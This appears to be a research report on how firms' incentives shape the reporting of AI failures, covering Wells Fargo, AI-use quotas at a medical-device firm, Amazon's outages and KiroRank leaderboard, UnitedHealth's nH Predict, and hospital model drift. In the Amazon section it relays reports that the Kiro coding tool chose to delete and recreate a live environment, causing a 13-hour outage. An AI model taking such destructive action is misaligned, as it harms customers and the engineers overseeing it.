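A clawback deters managers only if they expect it, so the timing of these recoveries limits what they could have achieved. The board treated leaders more leniently if they had made good-faith efforts to challenge the targets or escalate their concerns, but leniency granted afterwards can only influence later cases. An insurer that promised such leniency in advance would give its managers a reason to speak up.

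### Silence, punishment and dilution

Wells Fargo's records contain signs of three failures: employees who reported nothing, employees who lost their jobs after reporting, and managers who played down reported problems before the board saw them. An insurer with a failing claims tool would need different information to detect each one. Rechecking a random sample of claims would reveal errors that nobody reported. If handlers who report errors receive worse appraisals than similar colleagues, the insurer may be punishing them for reporting. If the error log contains 200 failures and the board's papers include only 20, someone has left most of them out.

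The remedies also differ, because protecting handlers from dismissal does not stop a director from editing their reports. To address that, the insurer could have someone whose pay does not depend on the tool send the full count directly to the board. Wells Fargo made a similar change in 2016, when it moved 4,100 risk employees from the business divisions to its central risk department.

### Hotlines, rewards and the cost of speaking up

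Tolstedt's claim that many complaints are a sign of a healthy culture has some support. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied internal reports at US public companies, using data from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other firms. Companies with more internal reports later faced fewer government fines and lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts. In a 2018 summary of their research, a one-standard-deviation increase in reporting was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years.

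This does not prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because managers who listen to employees may also break fewer rules. A board also cannot judge from an average across companies whether a rise in its own reports is good news. At Wells Fargo, reports increased while the quality of new accounts fell, which suggests that misconduct was increasing too.

Rewards seem to encourage people to report fraud outside the company. The 2010 version of Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of who exposes fraud covers 216 alleged cases at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. One possible explanation is that whistleblowers can claim a share of the money when the US government recovers losses from fraud against it, and health care companies receive a lot of government money. But health care employees might also find fraud easier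 to recognise. After speaking up, the whistleblower was fired, resigned under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties in 82% of the cases with a named employee.

This kind of reward would rarely help with AI failures, because it comes from money the government recovers. A claims tool that has become less accurate may lead to no fine or recovery, so the insurer itself would have to pay for the warning.

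*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that employees filed more safety complaints with OSHA after their state raised unemployment benefits. Higher benefits reduce the income an employee loses if fired for complaining. Employers do not set these benefits, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of companies, although a state's economy or laws may change at the same time. The study measured complaints to a regulator, and employees may respond differently when they decide whether to tell a manager.

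The most recent large dataset is NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). It covers 2.37 million reports made in 2025 at 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the highest figure so far. Organisations substantiated 16% of retaliation claims, while the median substantiation rate for all reports was 44%.

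A true retaliation claim can be hard to confirm, because the investigator has to establish why a manager acted and the employer is investigating itself. The low rate therefore does not mean that most claims are false. Complaints about workplace conduct can also be hard to judge, yet their median rate has been 38% to 40% over the past five years. NAVEX sells reporting systems, so it has a commercial interest in presenting high numbers of reports as a success. Its data come from its own customers, who may take reporting more seriously than other employers.

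NAVEX sorts reports into 24 risk types. Those named in its summary include retaliation, accounting and global trade, but none is specific to AI failures. The summary mentions AI only as a technology companies are adopting and as a tool that may be lengthening their investigations. A report about a faulty claims tool might go under "Other", a category NAVEX thinks may contain emerging risks. So these totals cannot show whether employees are reporting more or fewer AI failures.

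### Does an AI failure belong on a hotline?

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing outside the normal line of management. If the claims tool's accuracy drifts from 92% to 84%, nobody has necessarily done anything wrong. A handler who calls the ethics line about it has no one to accuse, and the investigator probably cannot test the model. The handler may also lack the protection that the two Wells Fargo managers had for reporting suspected fraud.

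A fault log that goes to people who can test and suspend the tool would suit such failures better. The hotline is still useful when someone hides what the log contains. If a claims director knows about the drop and tells the board that accuracy is stable, a handler can reasonably report that as misconduct.

Misconduct is easy to treat as ordinary error, as happened at Wells Fargo. The Community Bank's leaders called accounts that customers did not want or use "slippage" and considered them a normal part of selling. In September 2012 the division's head of planning told a risk committee that mismatches between products and customers were "managed within acceptable tolerance rates." Every AI tool makes some mistakes, so a manager can describe almost any error rate as acceptable. If the insurer sets a minimum accuracy of 90% in advance, a handler who learns that the tool has fallen to 84% can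 point to a breach of the rule instead of arguing that the errors matter.

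## AI-use targets at a medical-device company and at Amazon

Employees can often meet a usage target, such as a required number of AI queries a month, without doing any useful work, so the target may distort the figures that managers use to judge whether AI is succeeding. A field study at a Chinese medical-device company measured this distortion. At Amazon, a series of disputed outages raised the question of whether a firm will name AI as a cause when something breaks. However, the study did not measure reports of AI errors, and only one contested document in the Amazon evidence comes close to doing so.

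### Two hundred queries a month

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a company with about 9,000 workers and 46 branches, which they give the pseudonym MedTech Corp. In March 2025 the company gave employees outside production an AI assistant that could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60.

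After a month, only 14.8% of employees had tried the assistant. The chief executive's office then ordered all of the roughly 5,000 employees outside production to submit at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who missed the target once would receive a formal warning, and anyone who kept missing it would be fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59% had used the assistant at least once.

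Employees who used the assistant aimed for the target of 200 queries a month. Among those who used it in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. If people had used it only when their work called for it, they would not have stopped so often at the same round number. They also put off many of their queries until the end of the month. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of that month's queries, and each of the last few days for 7% to 8%.

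The researchers had the full text of every query. They classed a query as repeated if it exactly matched one that the same employee had sent earlier that month. They used a language model to classify queries as work-related or not, giving it the employee's position, branch and department, but not the date or the target in force. Their examples of off-task queries include a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish. Three people also classified 1,000 randomly chosen queries, and the model's labels agreed closely with the majority view.

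Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. A few of the repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer. But the true share of queries made just to meet the target was probably higher, because an employee could change one word to avoid an exact repeat, or ask a work question without caring about the answer.

### The cut to 100

In July 2025 headquarters lowered the target to 100 after branches reported that employees found 200 too time-consuming. It made this decision without checking what employees had typed, although nearly a third of the queries already in the company's logs were filler.

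The chief executive's office announced the cut in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches interpreted it differently. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched to the new target at once, eight more switched by December, and 15 kept enforcing the old one. This confusion made it possible to estimate the effect of the cut with a difference-in-differences design, which compares people whom a change has reached with people whom it has not:

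effect = change where the target fell − change over the same months where it stayed at 200

Suppose employees in one branch go from 110 queries a month to 90 after it switches, while those in a branch that still enforces the target of 200 go from 100 to 109. Without the switch, use in the first branch would probably also have risen by 9, so the fall of 20 understates the effect, which is estimated as −20 − 9 = −29. Gong and colleagues made this kind of comparison over ten months of data, adjusting for each employee's usual level of use and for anything that affected the whole company in a particular month.

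They found that the lower target reduced use by 29 queries per employee a month, or 30% of the average. Repeated and off-task queries fell by 26, about 90% of the reduction. Work-related queries that were not repeated fell by about 3, too little to distinguish from no change. Queries with the highest score for relevance to the employee's job increased by 11.5 a month.

The design assumes that, without the cut, AI use and sales would have followed the same trend in both groups of branches. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the researchers ran several checks:

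- Before the switch, trends in the two groups were similar, and no branch characteristic they tested predicted when a branch would switch.
- Employees in branches that kept the old target continued to stop near 200, so news of the lower target had apparently not changed their behaviour.
- When the researchers shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times, the false dates rarely produced effects as large as the real ones.
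- The results were similar when they left out the month of each switch, and when they used a method that never treats branches that have already switched as the comparison for later ones.

Some doubt remains about these estimates. Before the cut, employees averaged 88 queries a month in the branches that later switched and 67 in those that never did. That gap is sizable, though with so few branches it could be due to chance. Most of the switching happened in July, so only four earlier months are available for comparing trends. When the researchers let each branch have its own trend, the estimated fall in useful queries grew from about 3 to 9. Filler would then account for 73% of the decline instead of 90%, which is still most of it.

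The researchers could measure individual performance only for about 500 salespeople in eight branches. These salespeople's monthly sales rose by 7% after the target fell. With so few branches, the plausible range for the increase is wide, about 1% to 15%, although leaving out any single branch made little difference to the result.

The drop in filler queries explains only a small part of this increase. In the same data, each extra filler query in a month was associated with about 0.025% lower sales, so sending 28 fewer would account for a rise of about 0.7%. Salespeople may also have gained time at the end of the month because they no longer had to rush to fill their quota, but Gong and colleagues could not separate these explanations. The finding that the target produced filler is therefore much firmer than the finding that cutting it raised sales by 7%.

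### Filler queries and error reports

A manager who saw only the monthly counts could have concluded that employees had made the assistant part of their work. The multitask model predicts this kind of distortion when a firm rewards the one activity it can count. The study did not measure whether the target made anyone less willing to report a wrong answer. Gong and colleagues do not know whether employees used the assistant's answers, noticed mistakes in them, or told anyone about those mistakes.

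Filler queries could still make errors look rarer without changing anyone's willingness to report them. An employee who sends the same question five times on the last day of the month probably doesn't read the answers. Suppose staff send 690 genuine queries and report 23 wrong answers, a rate of 3.3%. If they add 310 filler queries and ignore the answers, they report the same 23 errors but the rate falls to 2.3%, so the assistant appears to have improved by almost a third although it hasn't changed.

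Managers also entered filler queries. After the target fell, they cut their repeated and off-task queries by about 32 a month, compared with 25 for other employees. A manager who has padded their own count has little reason to tell headquarters that the counts are inflated. Branches did pass on the complaint that the target took up too much time, and headquarters acted on it. But that complaint was about the target rather than inflated counts, and the people who made it stood to gain if headquarters agreed.

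### Amazon's AI goals and the December outage

Amazon develops AI coding tools, uses them and sells them to customers, so it is both a provider and a deployer. In July 2025 it released Kiro, a coding tool that can carry out a series of actions for an engineer. The same month, the founder of its smart-home business Ring announced that employees seeking promotion would have to show that they had used AI, according to *If Amazon Ring staff want a promotion, they must now prove they've used AI* (Lazarus, 2025). In November an internal memo urged engineers to use Kiro and said the company did not plan to support more AI coding tools from other firms, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025).

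Amazon's leaders also set a goal of 80% weekly use and closely tracked adoption, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Retail Systems' *Amazon employees 'inflate AI usage' numbers with unnecessary tasks* describes the goal as more than 80% of developers using AI each week.

Accounts conflict on whether this goal affected anyone's career. Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'* relays a report that managers could see how often each employee used AI tools, and that Amazon considered AI use in appraisals and promotions. Amazon later said it neither requires teams to use AI tools nor tracks use as a performance metric, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees found ways to game the system*. That statement is hard to reconcile with the promotion rule at Ring, though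 the rule covered only one business.

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing division, failed for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that the tool had decided to "delete and recreate the environment." According to GeekWire, the failure affected customers in mainland China who use Cost Explorer to track their cloud spending.

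Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI." It said an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption and had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting, and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. Both sides therefore agree that AI was involved but disagree about whether it caused the interruption.

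Employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had been involved in a second recent disruption. Amazon called the claim that this disruption had affected AWS "entirely false," then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. An outsider would leave it out of a count of AI failures at AWS but might include it in a count for all of Amazon.

### The March outages and the deleted reference

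Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026. On March 2, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout, and the company lost about 120,000 orders. According to internal documents described by NDTV, Amazon's AI coding assistant Q was one of the triggers. On March 5, the company lost 6.3 million orders in a larger outage, after someone changed a live system without following the formal documentation and approval process.

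Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the website's infrastructure, turned the next weekly operations meeting into a "deep dive" on the outages. A briefing note for the meeting, seen by the Financial Times and quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of several factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards.

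Someone deleted the reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from the document before the meeting. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website crashes*, credits the report of the deletion to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions. Fortune (2026) credits it to CNBC.

Amazon replied on its website that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. It said that in that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or affected AWS. Amazon described reviewing outages as a routine part of the weekly meeting, and denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its claims.

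Amazon tightened its rules for 90 days on about 335 systems that directly affect customers, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. Engineers needed extra approvals and more documentation before making critical changes. The rules covered critical changes in general, which is consistent with Amazon's denial that it had singled out AI.

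Amazon's reply does not settle whether the deleted reference was accurate, because it covers a few outages in one week, while the note was about a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. AI could have contributed to several earlier incidents even if it contributed to only one in March.

The deletion also does not show that incentives kept anyone silent. Somebody did write the reference, and the press accounts don't identify who removed it or what that person's pay depended on. Several motives are possible, and each would leave different evidence.

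| Possible reason for the deletion | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The reference was wrong or overstated | Technical reviews showing that AI played little part in the incidents since the third quarter of 2025 |
| Managers feared a leak or a lawsuit | Messages to or from lawyers or press officers before the deletion |
| Managers wanted to protect sales of Amazon's AI tools | Messages that mention customers or the tools' reputation |
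| Someone wanted to protect their adoption figures, pay or promotion | An adoption goal for the person who deleted it, and messages or testimony linking the goal to the edit |

The edit history would show who changed the document and when. But an adoption goal alone would not prove a motive, since a manager with such a goal might also correct a mistake.

Amazon could learn more by comparing the first drafts and final versions of many of the reviews its engineers already write after failures, in a process it calls Correction of Error. Suppose the first drafts name AI as a factor in 40 reviews by managers with adoption goals and in 40 by managers without them. If the final versions still name it in 20 of the first group and 36 of the second, ordinary editing would be unlikely to explain the difference, provided that both groups dealt with similar failures. Engineers from outside both groups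 would also have to recheck a sample of failures, because some managers might leave AI out of the first draft.

### The closing of the leaderboard

The pressure to use AI continued after the outages. In April, Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) relayed a report on adoption goals in the retail division, where the March outages had occurred. The division wanted 80% of its engineering teams to adopt "AI-native" practices, and about 60% had done so by February. It also expected at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold during the year.

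In May the Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were giving AI tools unnecessary tasks to increase their token counts. Firms often measure AI use and its cost in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. Amazon had told staff that the counts would not affect performance reviews, but several employees feared that managers were watching the counts anyway, according to Fortune (2026). At Meta, an employee had built a similar ranking of about 85,000 workers.

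On May 29 Amazon closed KiroRank, a leaderboard that ranked staff by their AI activity. The company's announcement said it had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, but employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. One employee said they had cheated after managers told them they weren't using AI enough. Amazon also said employees had created the leaderboard as a test version and that it was never formally approved.

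These accounts come from a few employees, so they cannot show how common the cheating was. They do suggest that a firm can create an incentive to cheat without meaning to. Employees who believe managers look at the ranking have a reason to inflate their counts, whatever the official appraisal policy.

Amazon replaced the leaderboard with a measure of the AI-assisted code that engineers release, according to the Miami Herald. The new measure is harder to inflate with pointless queries, but it could still discourage engineers from reporting faults if withdrawing faulty code lowers their score.

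### User error or AI error

The December outage probably required both an engineer with excessive permissions and a tool that chose to delete a live environment. The March incident that involved AI probably also required two errors, since the tool gave bad advice and the engineer followed it. Amazon nevertheless described the cause of the March incident as "unrelated to AI" and blamed user error that its systems had allowed to spread. Whether these incidents count as AI failures depends on the rule for counting them.

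| Failure | AI's part in it | Counted if AI must be the main cause? | Counted if AI need only contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, according to the Financial Times | No, on Amazon's account | Yes |
| Retail website, March 2026 | An AI tool gave an engineer inaccurate advice | No, on Amazon's account | Yes |

Amazon can therefore report no AI failures where someone else counts two. If the disruption counts as harm, both would qualify as incidents in the broad sense, which includes indirect harm. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the March outages as an AI failure, but it also repeats the claim about new senior reviews, which Amazon denies.

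Amazon's argument has some merit. An engineer with too much access can delete a live system by hand, and a firm that blames the AI tool may forget to fix the permissions. Counting every failure that involves AI can also mislead when nearly everyone uses it. If engineers use AI for 80% of their changes, about 80% of failures will involve AI even if it adds no risk.

A firm can deal with this by comparing failure rates. Suppose engineers make 8,000 changes with AI and 2,000 without it, and 100 of the 10,000 cause failures. If 80 of the failures involve AI, the rate is 1% in both groups. If 95 do, the rate is about 1.2% with AI and 0.25% without it, nearly five times as high. The firm would then need to check whether engineers had used AI for riskier changes. But it cannot compare the rates if it records failures only as "user error" without noting whether AI was involved.

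Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, argues that Amazon defended the reputation of AI at the expense of its engineers. He could not recall AWS publicly rebutting reports about an ordinary outage. This is a critic's impression, and Amazon was responding to reports it considered false. But how a failure is labelled does affect who takes the blame. The students in Park's study were more willing to report a software defect when an outside vendor was responsible than when they were responsible themselves. An engineer whose firm urges everyone to use an AI tool, then blames users for what the tool does, may likewise prefer not to mention it in an incident report, though nobody has tested this at Amazon.

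The same choice would matter at the home insurer. Suppose its claims-sorting tool misroutes 100 claims, 95 of them with a handler's approval, and staff report all 100. If the insurer classes every approved decision as handler error, the claims director sees only five AI failures. The insurer could avoid this by recording AI involvement separately from fault and by allowing more than one cause for each failure.

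## UnitedHealth's care-length predictions and the staff told to follow them

When a nurse extends a patient's stay beyond the date an algorithm predicted, her decision is evidence that the prediction was wrong. A firm that penalises overrides, which are human decisions that depart from an AI system's output, discourages its staff from producing this evidence. Journalists reported in 2023 that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth Group, had done this by setting a target for how closely patients' stays should match an algorithm's predictions. The case concerns AI directly, but it involves overrides rather than formal reports of failure, the public evidence does not include a count of overrides, and UnitedHealth denies the main allegations.

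### How the prediction entered decisions about care

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, lets members get their coverage through a private Medicare Advantage plan. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer generally saves money when a patient leaves a nursing facility sooner. Medicare covers a stay there only while the patient needs skilled nursing or therapy every day and cannot practically receive it elsewhere.

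naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought the company the following year for $2.5 billion. naviHealth developed the algorithm, nH Predict, and also uses it, so it is both provider and deployer. It works for other insurers too. UnitedHealth renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

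nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of about six million earlier patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists what the tool estimates: the length of the stay, the amount of therapy, how much function the patient will regain, the help needed at home and the risk of a return to hospital. It also shows where similar patients went after they left.

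About 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients during their stays and use the prediction to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs the facility. At that review, a coordinator can extend coverage but cannot end it. If she cannot establish that the patient still qualifies, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, the physicians who make every decision to deny coverage. Until May 2023, naviHealth's staff also ran an nH Predict report whenever they sent a medical director a request for admission to a nursing facility.

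### A margin of 1%

Internal documents showed that naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to the STAT investigation quoted in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Reports and lawsuits allege UnitedHealth uses AI algorithms to cut off care*. The margin had previously been 3%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, the reporters' summary of the series, calls the 1% an overall target and adds that employees had to follow the predictions almost exactly or face dismissal.

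An overall target allows one patient to stay longer if another leaves early, but a 1% margin leaves little room for this. If naviHealth applied the target to a coordinator with 20 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, she would have 340 predicted days. A 3% margin would give her about ten extra days across all 20 patients, and a 1% margin about three. With the 1% margin, one patient who needed four more days would put her over the target unless someone else went home early.

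In 2021, employees complained that more senior people were rejecting their attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays (STAT, 2023). Several of the patients were still ill enough to need daily infusions for infections. The Association of Health Care Journalists notes that medical reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued for more time. These complaints came before the 2023 target, so the target cannot explain them. They also show that pressure to follow the predictions did not silence everyone.

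Senate investigators obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from two competitors and UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a January 2022 presentation in which a coordinator uses nH Predict to determine the best placement for a patient still in hospital. That April, naviHealth told employees who took calls from hospitals and doctors not to guide the callers on the questions UnitedHealthcare used to decide requests.

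UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was introducing several kinds of automation during those years, so the rise cannot be attributed to nH Predict alone. The investigators called the figures troubling whether software or human judgement had produced them. The figures count denials of requests for advance approval, whereas the 1% target applied to how long patients stayed once admitted.

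### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide that helps staff and families plan for a patient's discharge. When patients' families sued in November 2023, a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. A naviHealth vice president has since said under oath that only medical directors deny coverage and that coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set review dates.

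STAT reporters Ross and Herman described a case that is hard to reconcile with the claim that physicians do not rely on the tool. The tool predicted that a patient would need a stay of 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that estimate in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and the payment denial followed two days later. She belonged to a different insurer's plan, and one case cannot show how often this happened.

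Even if a physician makes every denial, a target for coordinators can affect which cases reach the physician. A coordinator who extends a stay on her own authority moves further from the target, but she stays close to it if she refers the case and the physician ends coverage. The target therefore gives her a reason to refer the case rather than extend the stay.

### The lawsuit in late 2026

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern the insurance contract, which promised that clinical staff and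 physicians would make coverage decisions. The patients could therefore win without the court deciding whether nH Predict was accurate or whether the target discouraged overrides.

In the dispute over evidence, UnitedHealth offered documents to show that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. That would not rule out a measure based on length of stay, and it does not cover coordinators. The company argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. On March 9, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected that argument in its *Order* (2026) and required UnitedHealth to produce documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017. The company later got more time to produce them.

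These documents, like the personnel files at Wells Fargo, may not show whether anyone lost a job for overriding the tool. A UnitedHealth personnel director declared that managers' notes are not part of personnel records and that the records may describe a departure only as "voluntary" or "involuntary".

Discovery has so far produced sworn descriptions of how naviHealth uses the tool and more than 5,500 documents that UnitedHealth had handed over by February 2026, but it has not led to any court finding about targets or discipline. On September 1, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts and allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence. The defence responds to the patients' argument in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that they overpaid for their insurance. Three days later,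 UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the central allegations and noted that the court had not certified the case as a class action.

| Claim | Basis for it | UnitedHealth's position |
|---|---|---|
| naviHealth set a 1% target for 2023 | Internal documents obtained by STAT | Denies the paragraph of the complaint that includes it |
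| Staff who departed from the predictions faced discipline or dismissal | STAT's reporting, repeated in the complaint | Denies it |
| nH Predict decided coverage in place of physicians | The plaintiffs' allegation | Denies it |
| More than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal | The plaintiffs' "information and belief" | Denies it |

The denial in the first row is ambiguous because the same paragraph also alleges that UnitedHealth used the target to limit employees' discretion and punished those who deviated from it. The company may be denying that the target existed, or only the claims about its purpose and effects.

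### The "90% error rate"

News reports and social media posts often repeat the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which treats the share of denials reversed on appeal as the tool's error rate. The complaint also says roughly 0.2% of patients appeal, but that number comes from plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage.

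Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Potter writes that insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, and that patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. Out of every 100 denials, then, patients appealed about 12 and won about 10. Based on the appeals alone, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to about 98%, if none were.

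The reversal rate on appeal may differ from the error rate among all denials, because patients who appeal differ from those who do not. Patients with weak cases may see no point in appealing, which would push the reversal rate above the error rate. But appealing takes energy, and often help from a doctor or relative, so some very sick patients with strong cases may never appeal. An insurer could also lower its reversal rate without improving its other decisions, by approving only the requests it expected to lose on appeal. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using AI to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

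A reversed denial also does not necessarily mean that the prediction was wrong, because the appeal decides whether the patient met the coverage rules, sometimes using records the insurer had not seen. The Medicare Advantage figures cover every insurer and many kinds of care, most of which do not involve nH Predict.

### What a target for agreement hides

In an invented example, a tool predicts the length of stay for 1,000 patients and is wrong about 150 of them. Coordinators at first catch and override 120 of the wrong predictions, and they never override a correct one. The insurer then sets a target for agreement with the tool, and overrides fall to 20.

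| | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 150 | 150 |
| Overrides | 120 | 20 |
| Wrong predictions left in place | 30 | 130 |
| Agreement between staff and tool | 88% | 98% |
| Tool's true accuracy | 85% | 85% |

A manager who treats agreement as a measure of accuracy would conclude that the error rate had fallen from 12% to 2%. The tool has not improved, and more than four times as many patients now have a wrong prediction that nobody corrects. Agreement would stay high even if the tool became less accurate, as hospital prediction models can.

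The remaining 20 overrides do not show whether coordinators still notice the other errors and keep quiet or have stopped checking. The target discourages checking because a coordinator who finds an error must either miss the target or knowingly send a patient home too early.

Employees at the medical-device company could meet their AI-use targets with filler queries, but a target for agreeing with the AI is hard to meet without changing real decisions. If the home insurer required handlers to accept 98% of its claims tool's recommendations, a handler who had already rejected 2% of them would have to leave the next genuine claim the tool flagged in the fraud queue.

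Firms have a legitimate reason to limit overrides, because staff make mistakes too. If only half of the 120 overrides were right, then before the target staff would have left 90 wrong predictions in place and wrongly overridden another 60, making 150 bad decisions. If overrides fell to 20 and half were right, 140 wrong predictions would stand and staff would add 10 mistakes, which is still 150. A target would therefore reduce bad decisions only if most of the overrides it prevented were mistaken. The insurer would have to establish that before setting the target, because afterwards it would have few overrides left to examine. It would also have to weigh the cost of a few unnecessary days in a nursing facility against the risk of injury to a patient who leaves too early.

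### Predictions that make themselves come true

Comparing predicted stays with actual ones might not reveal the errors, because the end of payment affects when patients leave. Suppose a man needs 24 days of care but the tool predicts 17. The insurer stops paying on day 17 and his family takes him home. His record now shows a stay of 17 days, so the prediction looks accurate. If the tool's developer trains the next version on records like his, it will predict short stays for similar patients.

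It is unclear whether this has happened with nH Predict. UnitedHealth has disclosed that the model's data come only from stays in skilled nursing facilities, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota declined to make the company hand over the data or the source code. The lawsuit may therefore never reveal whether it has happened.

An insurer can test for this problem by asking clinicians who have not seen the predictions to assess a random sample of patients while they are still in the facility. In the example, a sample of 100 would contain about 15 wrong predictions, give or take seven, before and after the target was introduced. If the override rate had fallen from 12% to 2%, the insurer would know that its staff had stopped correcting the tool, not that the tool had improved. It could then stop counting agreement with the tool in appraisals and judge coordinators on whether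 independent reviewers supported their decisions, including decisions to follow the prediction.

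## Hospital prediction models whose accuracy falls over time

Many US hospitals use models that estimate how likely a patient is to develop a condition or die, so that staff can watch the patients most at risk. Such a model can lose accuracy, or drift, as patients, records or treatments change, even if nobody alters the model. The evidence on hospital models is directly about AI, but most of it measures the models' accuracy or whether hospitals test them. Little of it measures reporting, and none connects reporting with managers' pay.

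### How a model goes out of date

A prediction model learns from past patients, so its estimates stay accurate only while new patients resemble them. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* attributes this loss of accuracy, called drift, to changes in patient populations, information systems and clinical practice. An epidemic, for instance, can fill a hospital with people much sicker than those in the old data.

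Changes in how a hospital records data can also make a model less accurate. Suppose a model treats a missing blood test as a sign that the doctor was not worried. If the hospital's laboratory starts sending results under a new code that the model cannot read, every patient will appear untested, and the model will underestimate their risk. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites research in which new ways of measuring patients' characteristics made predictions less reliable in nine real cases.

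The same article gives EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, as an example of changed treatment. It quickly became outdated because patients' results were improving. A model like this eventually predicts too many deaths, which makes mediocre hospitals look good. A surgical unit with three deaths would seem excellent if the model predicted six, even if similar units now had only two.

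*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) measured how the accuracy of a model used by the US Veterans Health Administration changed over time. The model estimates each patient's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. The study used records of 7.2 million veterans and examined the tenth of patients with the highest scores each year. In the first year, 18.3% of this group were hospitalized or died within 90 days. Four years later, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the share was 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. Accuracy had barely changed before the pandemic.

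Most of this fall seems to come from a drop in the share of veterans who went into hospital or died, from 3.8% to 3.0% of all patients. The model still put a tenth of patients in the high-risk group, so the group contained fewer real cases. The model caught about 48% of the cases in both years, so it could still rank patients about as well as before. The drift still mattered because several offices use the high-risk group to check whether the sickest veterans receive palliative care.

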